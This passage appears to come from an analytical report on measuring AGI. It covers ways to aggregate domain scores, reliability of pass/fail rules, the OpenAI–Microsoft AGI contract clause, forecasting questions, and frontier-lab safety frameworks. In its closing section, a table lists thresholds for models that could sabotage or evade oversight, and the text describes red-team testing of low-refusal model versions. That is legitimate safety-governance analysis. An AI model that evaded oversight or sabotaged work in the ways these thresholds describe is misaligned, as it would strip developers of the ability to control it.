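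Ilić and Gignac's results suggest a wider problem, which is that categories of human ability may not fit AI models. They used Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory to sort their 12 tests into four human abilities, but the statistical model based on this grouping gave impossible results, including negative variances. In one test, HellaSwag, an AI model chooses the ending that best fits a short description, such as one of a dog running around to avoid a bath. They classed it as a test of reasoning about new problems, yet it correlated at 0.95 with a test they had classed as reading and at only 0.45 with an elementary mathematics test in its own group. Knowledge and reading, which the theory separates, merged into one factor.

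Abilities that are distinct in people may therefore not be distinct in language models, which weakens the case for giving each human domain an equal share of an AGI score. But Ilić and Gignac had to fit existing AI benchmarks into human categories, which may be why the abilities did not look distinct. Tests designed from the start to measure each ability might separate them better.

### Evidence that would favour each side

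The most direct check, proposed by Epoch AI, is to test models on something unusual that was in none of their training data and see whether scores track general capability. If they did, even among models of similar age and size, the case for a single threshold would be much stronger. But outsiders do not know what developers train on, so they cannot tell what is unusual for a model. A developer could run a cleaner experiment by training one copy of a model heavily on accounting, for example, and then testing it on music and memory as well. Improvement in all three would point to the "deep" world.

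Supporters of a single threshold would also need human scores to show that models at the pass mark do at least as well as a typical adult on abilities the test leaves out. Even one model that passed but could not remember last month's work would count against the threshold, however strongly the scores correlated.

A criteria set would gain support if abilities fell into a few groups that stayed the same from one generation of models to the next. Krakauer found some stable groupings, but after he removed the general factor, the correlation between competition mathematics and PhD-level science dropped from 0.92 among his 2023–24 models to 0.13 among the next group of models. He had only a handful of models, so this may not hold up. If larger samples show that the groupings change every year, any fixed list of domains will go out of date, and publishing a profile without a verdict will be the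 safer choice. The case for a profile would also grow if companies' models came to have different strengths and weaknesses, as well as different overall levels of ability.

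## How domain scores become a verdict

The verdict depends on how graders combine the domain scores, whatever list of domains they use. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues graded GPT-5 out of ten in each of ten domains. In the order of their list, the scores were 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3, with the zero for long-term memory storage.

| Rule | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|
| Average | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 0% |
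| Minimum | 0% |
| Domains with a grade of at least 7 | 4 of 10 |
| Domains with a grade of at least 5 | 5 of 10 |
| Domains with a grade of at least 4 | 8 of 10 |

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten grades multiplied together, so a single zero makes the whole result zero.

Under an eight-of-ten rule like the one in Marcus and Brundage's bet, GPT-5 would count as an AGI with a pass mark of 4 but fall well short with a pass mark of 5. It scores exactly 4 in working memory, memory retrieval and visual processing, so losing a point in any of them would make it fail at the lower mark too. The scale provides no basis for choosing 4 over 5 or 7, because the grades are not percentiles. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the choice by requiring full marks in every domain.

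### What a sum takes for granted

Adding scores assumes that a point is worth the same in every domain. Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that putting two scores on a scale from zero to one does not make them comparable, since a rise of 0.05 in law may be a bigger improvement than the same rise in mathematics.

Reynolds accepts letting strengths offset weaknesses in an index that only describes a system, but not when one kind of failure makes the system unfit for its job. For example, if a lawyer's AI assistant cites a case that doesn't exist, its high score in mathematics doesn't make up for the error.

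Choosing different weights does not avoid the problem. Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna (2019) explained in *Step 6*, part of a European Commission training course on building indexes, that the weights in an average set how much of a gain in one component makes up for a loss in another. With equal weights, a successor to GPT-5 could lose three points in reading and writing, gain three in speed, and still score 57%.

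*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) recommends publishing the equally weighted score beside scores that give more weight to the abilities it considers central. In its sample report, the score is 58% with equal weights and 52–61% with the others. A difference of more than ten points between the two methods suggests that the system's abilities are uneven. Publishing both shows how much the weights affect the result, but each score is still an average.

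### The generalised mean

The average, the geometric mean and the minimum all belong to one family, the generalised mean. For *n* scores, from *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* sets how much high scores can offset low ones. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, so mathematicians define M(0) as its limit, the geometric mean. At *p* = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

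A system that scores 90% in one domain and 10% in another has an average of 50%, a geometric mean of 30%, a harmonic mean of 18% and a minimum of 10%. A system that scores 50% in both domains gets 50% whatever exponent is used in the generalized mean.

The exponent also affects which improvements raise the overall score most. Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna give the example of a country that scores 10 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation. An extra point for either water or sanitation raises the average by 4.5%. The same point raises the geometric mean by 4.1% if it goes to water and by 20.4% if it goes to sanitation.

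The United Nations faced this choice with its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains that in 2010 the index switched from the average to the geometric mean, so that high income, for instance, could no longer fully make up for short lives. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), from New York University's Development Research Institute, applied both formulas to the same data and found that the new one substantially lowered the scores of countries near the bottom, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa. If the makers of an AGI score changed its formula, they would need to recalculate the old scores too, or readers could mistake the effect of the new formula for a change in the machines' abilities.

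Applying the generalised mean to GPT-5's grades shows how much of the disagreement comes from its zero for memory storage. The last column shows the results if GPT-5 had earned one point there instead.

| Exponent | Name | GPT-5 | With 1 out of 10 for storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 57% | 58% |
| 0.5 | | 49% | 54% |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0% | 49% |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0% | 37% |
| Minus infinity | Minimum | 0% | 10% |

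### Averaging over the exponents

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, but he does not settle on one exponent. He thinks the ordinary average hides serious weaknesses, while the strictest means give almost no credit for real progress. He therefore calculates the generalised mean at every exponent from −1 to 1 and averages the results:

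coherence score = ½ ∫ M(*p*) d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1

The coherence score is the average height of the curve on a graph of M(*p*) against *p*. A system with the same score in every domain has a flat curve, so its coherence score equals its ordinary average. An uneven system's coherence score is lower than its ordinary average. Fourati gives GPT-5 a coherence score of 24% and GPT-4 a score of 7%. He used an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5, and the current grades give it a coherence score of about 23%.

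The method requires choosing a range of exponents instead of a single exponent. Averaging over exponents from 0 to 1, instead of from −1 to 1, would give GPT-5 a score of about 45%. The method also weights all exponents in the range equally, and all domains equally.

GPT-5's coherence score is low mostly because it got zero for memory storage. A single point there would raise the score from 23% to 48%, and two more points would raise it only to 54%. Fourati tested an increase to three points and took the large gain as a sign that modest progress in the weakest domain matters a great deal. But most of the gain comes from the first point, so the score depends heavily on whether a grader awards one point or none, which is a fine distinction to make by hand.

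A zero also makes the formula divide by zero when the exponent is negative, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. If a zero instead counted as 1% of full marks, GPT-5's coherence score would be 36%.

The result also depends on how finely the list divides abilities. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is an average over several skills, including a zero for adapting to feedback. When Fourati takes the geometric mean of those skills with the same weights, reasoning falls to 19%. The same method lowers hearing from 60% to about 1%. He concludes that even 24% overstates GPT-5's ability. But a longer list of narrower domains would contain more zeros, so splitting the domains differently could make a system's score collapse even if its abilities stayed the same.

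GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, and Fourati supports his measure by noting that the 24% it gives the model is closer to those scores than the model's average is. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark's designers decide how hard it is, and leading models scored close to 90% on the same puzzles by the middle of 2026. Fourati also applied the measure to 17 benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 67%. That score is not comparable with GPT-5's 24%, because the 17 benchmarks did not test whether a model keeps what it learns. Fourati says such a percentage measures progress towards AGI only if the tests cover every essential ability.

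The method's most important assumption is that a weakness in one domain limits the whole system. Good evidence supports this in people, who reason worse when they can hold little in mind. It is less clear for AI, since GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics while scoring zero on memory storage. Poor memory storage will matter in a job that lasts for months, but a measure that applies the same penalty to every use will be too harsh for some and too lenient for others.

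### What systems that pass have in common

A rule that counts passes avoids the problem of comparing points across domains, because it needs only a pass mark in each. The cost is that two systems can pass with different abilities. If a rule requires *k* items from a list of *n*, two systems that pass must share at least

2*k* − *n*

items. Together they have at least 2*k* passes to fit into *n* items, so at least 2*k* − *n* items must hold two. Under the five-of-nine rule for depression, two patients may share only one symptom. Under an eight-of-ten rule, two AI systems must share at least six abilities. If 2*k* is no larger than *n*, they may share none.

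The guaranteed overlap shrinks as more systems pass. Three systems that each pass eight of ten domains must have at least four passed domains in common, and four such systems must have at least two. Five may have none in common, because their failures, two per system, can cover all ten domains.

### Errors near the pass mark

Graders will also make mistakes. Suppose they judge each of ten domains correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that a system that truly passes all ten gets ten correct verdicts is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a rule that requires all ten would wrongly reject it about 40% of the time. A rule that requires only eight would reject it much less often, but could also accept systems with real weaknesses in one or two domains.

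| Domains the system truly passes | Chance of passing if the rule requires all ten | Chance of passing if it requires eight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 99% |
| 9 | 3% | 93% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 69% |
| 7 | Less than 0.1% | 10% |

These figures are only a guide. If one faulty harness affected every test, the errors would not be independent, and the chance of ten correct verdicts would be higher than 60%. Graders are also much more likely to err when a system is close to the pass mark. With a pass mark of 4, they could easily misjudge any of GPT-5's three grades of exactly 4, but would be very unlikely to misjudge its perfect grade in mathematics.

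Medical schools have the same difficulty. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) examined 147 students at Heidelberg who had to pass two written exams and a practical one. Each exam was fairly reliable on its own, but a statistical model estimated how closely the combined verdict matched students' true competence and gave a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of only 0.49. By the study's estimate, the rule caught 82% of the students who were below standard, but nearly two thirds of those it failed were competent. Because so few students were below standard, even a small error rate among the others produced more wrong failures than right ones.

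### Making the verdict more reliable

Graders can report a range for each score and allow "unresolved" as a verdict. Suppose the pass mark is 70% and a system answers 74 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 83%, so the system's true rate could be above or below the mark. With 740 correct answers out of 1,000, the interval would run from about 71% to 77%, and the system would pass. Reynolds applies a similar rule to an invented legal research tool that is allowed defects in at most 3% of its memos. The tool fails if the whole estimated range is above 3%, and the question stays open if the range includes values on both sides of 3%.

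Repeating the tests also helps, as long as a system can't pass a domain on one lucky result. If three teams grade every domain independently and the majority decides, accuracy in each domain rises from 95% to 99.3%, and a system that truly meets the standard in all ten domains is passed 93% of the time instead of 60%. Repetition doesn't fix a badly written question, which can mislead all three teams in the same way.

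Heidelberg let students retake each exam twice, and one pass was enough. Möltner and colleagues estimated that more than half of the students below standard would eventually pass without learning anything more, while hardly any competent student would fail. An AI company that runs a test many times and publishes its best result gets the same advantage.

A count can include compulsory items, much as a diagnosis of depression requires low mood or a loss of interest. If an eight-of-ten rule made reasoning and memory storage compulsory, every system that passed would have both. GPT-5 would fail at any pass mark above zero. The rule would also be less tolerant of grading mistakes in those two domains, so a system that truly met the mark in all ten would pass about 90% of the time, down from 99%. Graders should therefore test the compulsory domains most thoroughly.

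Finally, a category can have different thresholds for entering and leaving. The UN Committee for Development Policy (2023) uses them for the list of least developed countries, whose members get trade preferences and other support. A country must score 60 or below on an index of health and education, among other conditions, to join the list, and must reach 66 for that index to count towards leaving. A small change in the score of a country at 63 therefore does not change its status.

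A country must also qualify to leave at two consecutive reviews, which are three years apart. The committee's *Handbook on the Least Developed Country Category* (2024) says this asymmetry is deliberate and stops countries from moving in and out because of short-term changes. *The 2024 triennial review of the list of least developed countries* (2024) reports that Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania had qualified to leave for the first time, so they must wait until 2027. Zambia had qualified earlier but no longer did, because its income had fallen. The committee also uses its judgement, and it put off a decision on Myanmar, which had met all three criteria for the third review in a row, because the figures did not reflect the damage since the military takeover in 2021.

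An AGI rule could similarly require a system to pass eight domains in two separate gradings, and withdraw the verdict only if it later passed fewer than six. Testers would not need to wait three years, since they can regrade an unchanged copy of a model within weeks. The lower threshold for withdrawal would prevent a small drop after an update or a slightly stricter grader from reversing the verdict.

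### Matching the rule to the purpose

An average is the best of these rules for tracking progress. It uses every grade, it changes smoothly as a system improves, and errors in different domains partly cancel out. If each of GPT-5's ten grades were typically off by one point, and the errors were independent, the average would typically be off by only about three percentage points. By contrast, lowering the pass mark by one point raises the count of passes from five to eight.

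An average score can stay steady while the individual scores behind it change a lot. Reynolds shows this with data that Zhang and colleagues published in 2026 on 32 model-benchmark pairs. Adding irrelevant text to the questions typically moved a model's average score by less than one percentage point, but its scores on individual questions moved by almost seven points on average.

To decide whether a system can replace a person, an employer should look at its lowest score among the abilities the job requires. An assistant that forgets its instructions overnight can't make up for it by being good at mathematics. If a job needed only reading, writing and mathematics, GPT-5's lowest score would be 10, the maximum. If the job also needed long-term memory, the lowest score would be zero, unless the system could manage with written notes. The lowest of several uncertain scores tends to come out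 too low, so the weakest abilities need the most testing.

A count of domains passed suits a rough label that many people can share, because it is easy to explain and check and tolerates a mistake or two. The pass mark should reflect what people can do. If human abilities were independent, only about 5% of adults would reach the median in at least eight of ten domains, but 53% would reach the 25th percentile in that many. Since the label refers to ordinary human ability, the lower mark is more sensible, but learning and memory should be compulsory.

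## Contracts, pledges and forecasts that depend on the word AGI

From 2019 until April 2026, the terms of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had built an AGI. The two companies several times changed how they would decide this, before removing the question from the contract. OpenAI has also made a public promise that depends on AGI, and nearly two thousand forecasters on one website have predicted when AGI will arrive.

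### Licensing "pre-AGI" technology

In 2019 OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power. It thought that building a product to raise the money would change its focus, so it decided to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement through OpenAI's announcements.

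This limit also had a nonfinancial purpose. The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI at the time had reserved the right to govern any AGI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that because Microsoft's rights excluded AGI, OpenAI could have chosen not to sell AGI if that was best for humanity.

The 36-page contract between Microsoft and OpenAI became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a copy of an item from The Verge, the companies took their definition of AGI, including the phrase "most economically valuable work", almost word for word from OpenAI's charter. They didn't need a test for it because OpenAI's board could declare AGI on whatever evidence it found convincing.

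An early declaration of AGI would have freed OpenAI's best technology from Microsoft's licence, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Fortune (2025) reports that the power to declare AGI gave OpenAI possible leverage over Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion and worried about a premature declaration. OpenAI could not use this power lightly, though, since it relied on Microsoft's money and data centres and might have had to defend its decision in court.

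The clause also made it awkward for OpenAI to study AGI. eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence Key to OpenAI & Microsoft Rift* (2025) summarises a WIRED report that an unreleased OpenAI paper on AGI could complicate the companies' negotiations. Any AGI scale OpenAI's researchers published might have become evidence for either side.

### A profit of $100 billion

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial test for AGI that sounded easier to check. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under this agreement, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the roughly $100 billion in maximum total profits it owed its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

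This profit threshold is a sensible way to protect an investor, because Microsoft would keep its rights until the technology could generate the promised returns. But it is a poor test of general intelligence, because profit depends on prices, costs and competitors as well as on what a system can do. If three companies sold equally general systems, competition could keep all their profits low for years. A narrow system that was extremely good at placing advertisements, and could do nothing else, might make $100 billion.

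The measure was also less exact than it looks. The reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate profits, as does *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’*. Somebody would therefore have had to forecast a new system's earnings, and OpenAI's forecast could have been much higher than Microsoft's. Requiring profits that OpenAI had already made would have prevented that dispute, because accountants can add those up, but the declaration might then have come years after the technology.

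A high profit threshold favoured Microsoft because it delayed the end of Microsoft's rights. It also weakened OpenAI's threat to declare AGI early, since the board would struggle to justify the declaration with a capable but unprofitable model.

### An independent panel

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI (2025) announced that, under the deal, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

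| Microsoft's benefit | If the panel verified AGI in 2028 | If the panel never verified AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | Continues through 2032 | Continues through 2032 |
| Use of OpenAI's confidential research methods | Ends in 2028 | Ends after 2030 |
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Agreement ends in 2028 | Agreement continues |
| Exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud service, Azure | Ends in 2028 | Continues |

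The verdict mattered less than before because Microsoft would keep access to the models even after AGI. OpenAI still gained from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, but Microsoft's new stake brought their interests closer together. For every $100 that OpenAI stopped sharing, Microsoft would lose $100 in income, but as a shareholder it would own about $27 of the money OpenAI kept.

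A panel can consider things that a profit figure leaves out, such as whether a system keeps what it learns or how often it fails. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the companies did not say who would sit on this panel, what criteria it would use or what they meant by AGI. In a joint podcast, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made clear that they had no shared definition. Without stated criteria, honest experts could have reached opposite verdicts.

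The panel also had no stated power to act until OpenAI declared AGI. Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration, which the panel could have rejected. But if OpenAI had built an AGI without declaring it, the panel would have had nothing to verify.

Meanwhile, Altman was moving to a different goal. He and Jakub Pachocki, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said they wanted to develop a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder points out that they planned to "define what that means" when the time came, so the new goal was as hard to check as the old one.

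One part of the agreement does use a measurable limit. Microsoft could now pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. An auditor can check these limits without having to judge how intelligent the models are.

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners. They included Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business. Amazon competes with Microsoft in cloud computing, and the same day OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure people that their partnership had not changed. The companies said that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same" but did not give the definition there, so outsiders could not tell whether the panel would have to assess economically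 valuable work, potential profits or something else.

### Fixed dates

Two months later the companies removed the trigger. Under the agreement OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause.

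Under these terms, nobody has to decide whether AGI has been reached, and neither company gains from an early or late declaration. That is why Brockman could tell reporters in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. If he had said "I think we're there" under the October terms, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know whether that counted as a declaration, and the panel might have had to decide whether to rely on Astra's 62.7% or its 99.9%.

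A fixed date is a compromise between the two companies' forecasts. OpenAI must share its revenue for two years longer than if a panel would have verified AGI in 2028, subject to the cap, while Microsoft's income ends about five years sooner than if the panel would have waited until 2035. Both companies accepted that risk in exchange for knowing when their obligations end, which seems a good bargain for a business deal.

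But the original exclusion was meant to keep AGI under the nonprofit's control whenever it came. A date could not do this, because a licence that runs to 2032 covers harmless and dangerous models alike. OpenAI had already given up that protection in October 2025, when it extended Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI. The nonprofit can still block a release on safety grounds, but it has no separate right to govern AGI, according to Not For Private Gain.

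### The promise to help a rival

In a more unusual part of the charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions.

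The promise was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but its legal force is doubtful. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the 2025 restructuring, they required the new company to adopt the charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this one of their key concessions. But Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it is not there.

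In *Our principles*, published the day before the new Microsoft agreement, Sam Altman (2026) expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it goes further. This is a weaker commitment than the charter's promise, since companies can collaborate on safety while competing for customers. Altman promises to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he doesn't mention the charter or say whether its promise still applies.

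It would be hard to know whether anyone had triggered the promise. Shane Legg's forecast from November 2026, which gives "minimal AGI" a better-than-even chance of arriving before 2028, is similar to the charter's condition but differs in two ways. Legg estimated the chance that anyone would build it, whereas the charter refers to a particular project. If there were a 65% chance that somebody would succeed, and three companies were equally likely to be first, each would have only about a 22% chance. Legg's "minimal AGI" also wouldn't have to outperform people at most paid work, which the charter's definition requires.

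OpenAI would then have to judge whether the rival was safety-conscious and shared the right values. It would have a strong reason to say no, because saying yes would mean giving up a very valuable business. Outsiders could not easily check its judgment, because the leading companies keep their strongest models private for a time. If Brockman is right that AGI has already arrived, no rival can come close to building it before OpenAI does, so OpenAI could release itself from the promise by declaring AGI.

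### Forecasts and the last item on the list

A prediction about AGI can be checked only if the forecaster defines AGI in advance. The investor Nathan Benaich did not define the term in his *State of AI Report 2026*, which ends its list of nine predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) asks in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* how Benaich will grade it. Benaich is unusually willing to grade himself, and scored his ten predictions from the previous year as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. His rule that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them does not help with "AGI 2027", which states none.

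Lee contrasts this with LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. In a survey in April and May 2026, the panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050. Some of the 23-year gap between the forecasts must come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but nobody can say how much without a definition from Benaich.

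The forecasting site Metaculus defines a general AI system as a single system that meets all four of its requirements, each of which at least some people can meet. One requirement is a conversation test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question, gives the rules for that test, and Longterm Wiki lists the other three areas.

| Area | What the system must do |
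|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Robotics | Assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions |
| Knowledge | Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 90% on average |
| Programming | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a set called APPS |

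The model car is the only criterion that requires a robot. A system could do most office work, run a laboratory's computers and prove new theorems for years before anybody gave it robotic hands and a model car to assemble, and the question would stay open until then. The company with the best language model may not work on robots, and it has no particular reason to film one assembling a model car.

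When a forecasting question requires several criteria to all be met, adding more makes the forecast date later, even if each criterion is reasonable. Suppose forecasters think each of the four has an 80% chance of being met by 2030. If the four were independent, the chance of meeting them all by then would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Forecasters could therefore expect each ability by 2030 but all four only later. The more the abilities tend to improve together, the smaller this effect is.

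The list may also be too easy to satisfy, because a system could pass all four tests and still not work independently enough to replace a human worker, as Longterm Wiki warns. None of the tests checks whether the system remembers what it learned a month earlier.

Metaculus also has a question with easier criteria, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), from January 2020. The system doesn't need a robot, but it must pass a less demanding Turing test, work out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s Atari game in which the player explores a maze of rooms.

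In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, counted three of these four as done, with only the Atari game left, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the sentences to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, and the question requires one system that can do everything. A current model could very probably repeat all three results, but somebody would have to test it and publish the evidence. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader bet against success because of both the Atari game and the single-system requirement.

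The standard for the Turing test comes from the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest last held in 2019. Metaculus resolved *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), its question about the relevant medal, as "Ambiguous". The question about weakly general AI can still be resolved because it allows an equivalent test, but someone must decide what counts as equivalent.

In October 2025, forecasters expected a weakly general system in October 2027 and a general one in June 2033. When last checked in the second half of 2026, both questions were still open, and Metaculus showed 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. After 10 November, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* gave 15 April 2030 for the general system. The uncertainty is large; when the estimate was November 2030, the middle half of the forecast ran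 from March 2028 to October 2036.

The forecast for the harder question moved forward by about three years, while the forecast for the easier one moved by six weeks. AI improved enormously in that time, and Astra mastered unfamiliar video games, so a lack of ability probably does not explain why the easier forecast barely moved. Forecasters may be waiting for someone to have an AI play an old Atari game under the right conditions, and the question does not close until 2200.

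### Who can call in the promise

Forecasters can tolerate an odd requirement because little happens if the question stays open for another year, but in a contract the delay costs somebody money. Marcus and Brundage avoided an open-ended wait by giving their bet a deadline. Similarly, under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's rights to research methods would end after 2030 even if the panel never verified AGI. The agreement had no announced fallback for the revenue share, which could have continued for as long as the experts disagreed.

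A number works best when it measures what the parties care about. If Microsoft and OpenAI wanted to ensure investors got their money back, they could have counted profits already paid and left out the word AGI. A date is even simpler for dividing revenue, and the companies lost little by choosing one.

The promise to help a rival cannot rely on a date or a single score, because a date would not show which company was ahead and no single score would show whether its leaders cared about safety. The promise needs a panel with members whom both companies trust, access to their unreleased models and a published standard for what counts as "close". The panel would also need the power to start an inquiry without OpenAI's permission. On Manifold, a commenter refused to bet on a question that depended on the agreement of "industry experts", whom the commenter considered biased. OpenAI's competitors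 would have more reason than the commenter to object if the panel were made up of OpenAI employees.

No such panel exists, but the 2025 agreement already requires OpenAI's senior executives to be available to meet the attorneys general at least every three months. Members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. The attorneys general could use those meetings to ask whether OpenAI thinks any rival has met the charter's condition, and what evidence would change its mind.

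## Safety frameworks and laws that use capability thresholds

OpenAI's promise to help a rival depends on AGI, but its rules for its own models use governance triggers that each concern a particular danger, such as whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Governance triggers are findings about a system that create a duty. Many other companies have similar rules. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write safety policies, and by the end of 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one.

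### Danger without generality

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by ten domains of ability and define dangerous systems separately. A "pandemic AI" could engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. A "cyberwarfare AI" could plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids. A "recursive AI" could do all AI research and development without human help, and so create much more advanced systems.

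A system could fit one of these definitions long before it was an AGI. Failing to keep a musical beat or forgetting last week's conversation would lower its AGI score, but neither weakness would stop it from attacking a power grid. A system could also be an AGI without being a pandemic AI, since it could match well-educated adults in all ten domains and, like most of them, be unable to engineer a virus.

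A government that waited for AGI before requiring safeguards might therefore act too late. It also could not tell from a declaration of AGI which safeguards to require, because laboratories that sell DNA and companies that run power grids need different protection.

### Three company frameworks

The table compares the April version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI applied the April 2025 version of its framework to GPT-6 Astra.

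| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps a novice make a known weapon. Critical: helps an expert create a new kind, or makes one with no human help | Helps people with basic technical training make a known weapon, or replaces the rare experts needed for a new one | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
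| Cyberattack | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | No separate threshold | Helps with major attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| Automated AI research | High: as useful as a mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical: fully automates research, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Replaces all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI |
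| Escaping human control | Under study, no threshold | Could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Could evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of control |
| Manipulating people | Left out since April 2025 | No threshold | An exploratory threshold |

The threshold for automated research is the closest to AGI. Anthropic's version resembles Nilsson's employment test, but it covers the research jobs at one company instead of most jobs in the economy.

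OpenAI begins an assessment with automated tests whose warning levels it sets in advance. It can then order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. OpenAI's staff weigh all the evidence together rather than letting any one test result decide. They test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, using the best harness available, because a determined attacker would want the same. They treat the result as a minimum, since someone may later find a better harness. People judging whether Astra was an AGI could argue about which of its two ARC-AGI-3 scores to believe, but testers looking for a danger have good reason to use the higher one.

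Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level so that it examines a model more closely before the model can reach that level between assessments. When judging automated research, the company can also consider how much AI has sped up its own work. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the best tests were changing too often. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it argues for its conclusions about each danger.

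In all three companies, insiders make the decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic must get an outside review when a model passes the automated-research threshold and the public report omits important information, or when the trust asks for one. Google DeepMind's framework assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function".

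Outsiders therefore have to trust that a company keeps enough qualified people to do this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded in July the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has determined what those safeguards should be. Google DeepMind must judge the remaining risk acceptable, and for the most serious thresholds it must support that judgement with a written safety case. Anthropic lists the steps it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do. It separately lists the steps it thinks the whole industry should take, but does not promise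 to take those alone.

### One dangerous ability is enough

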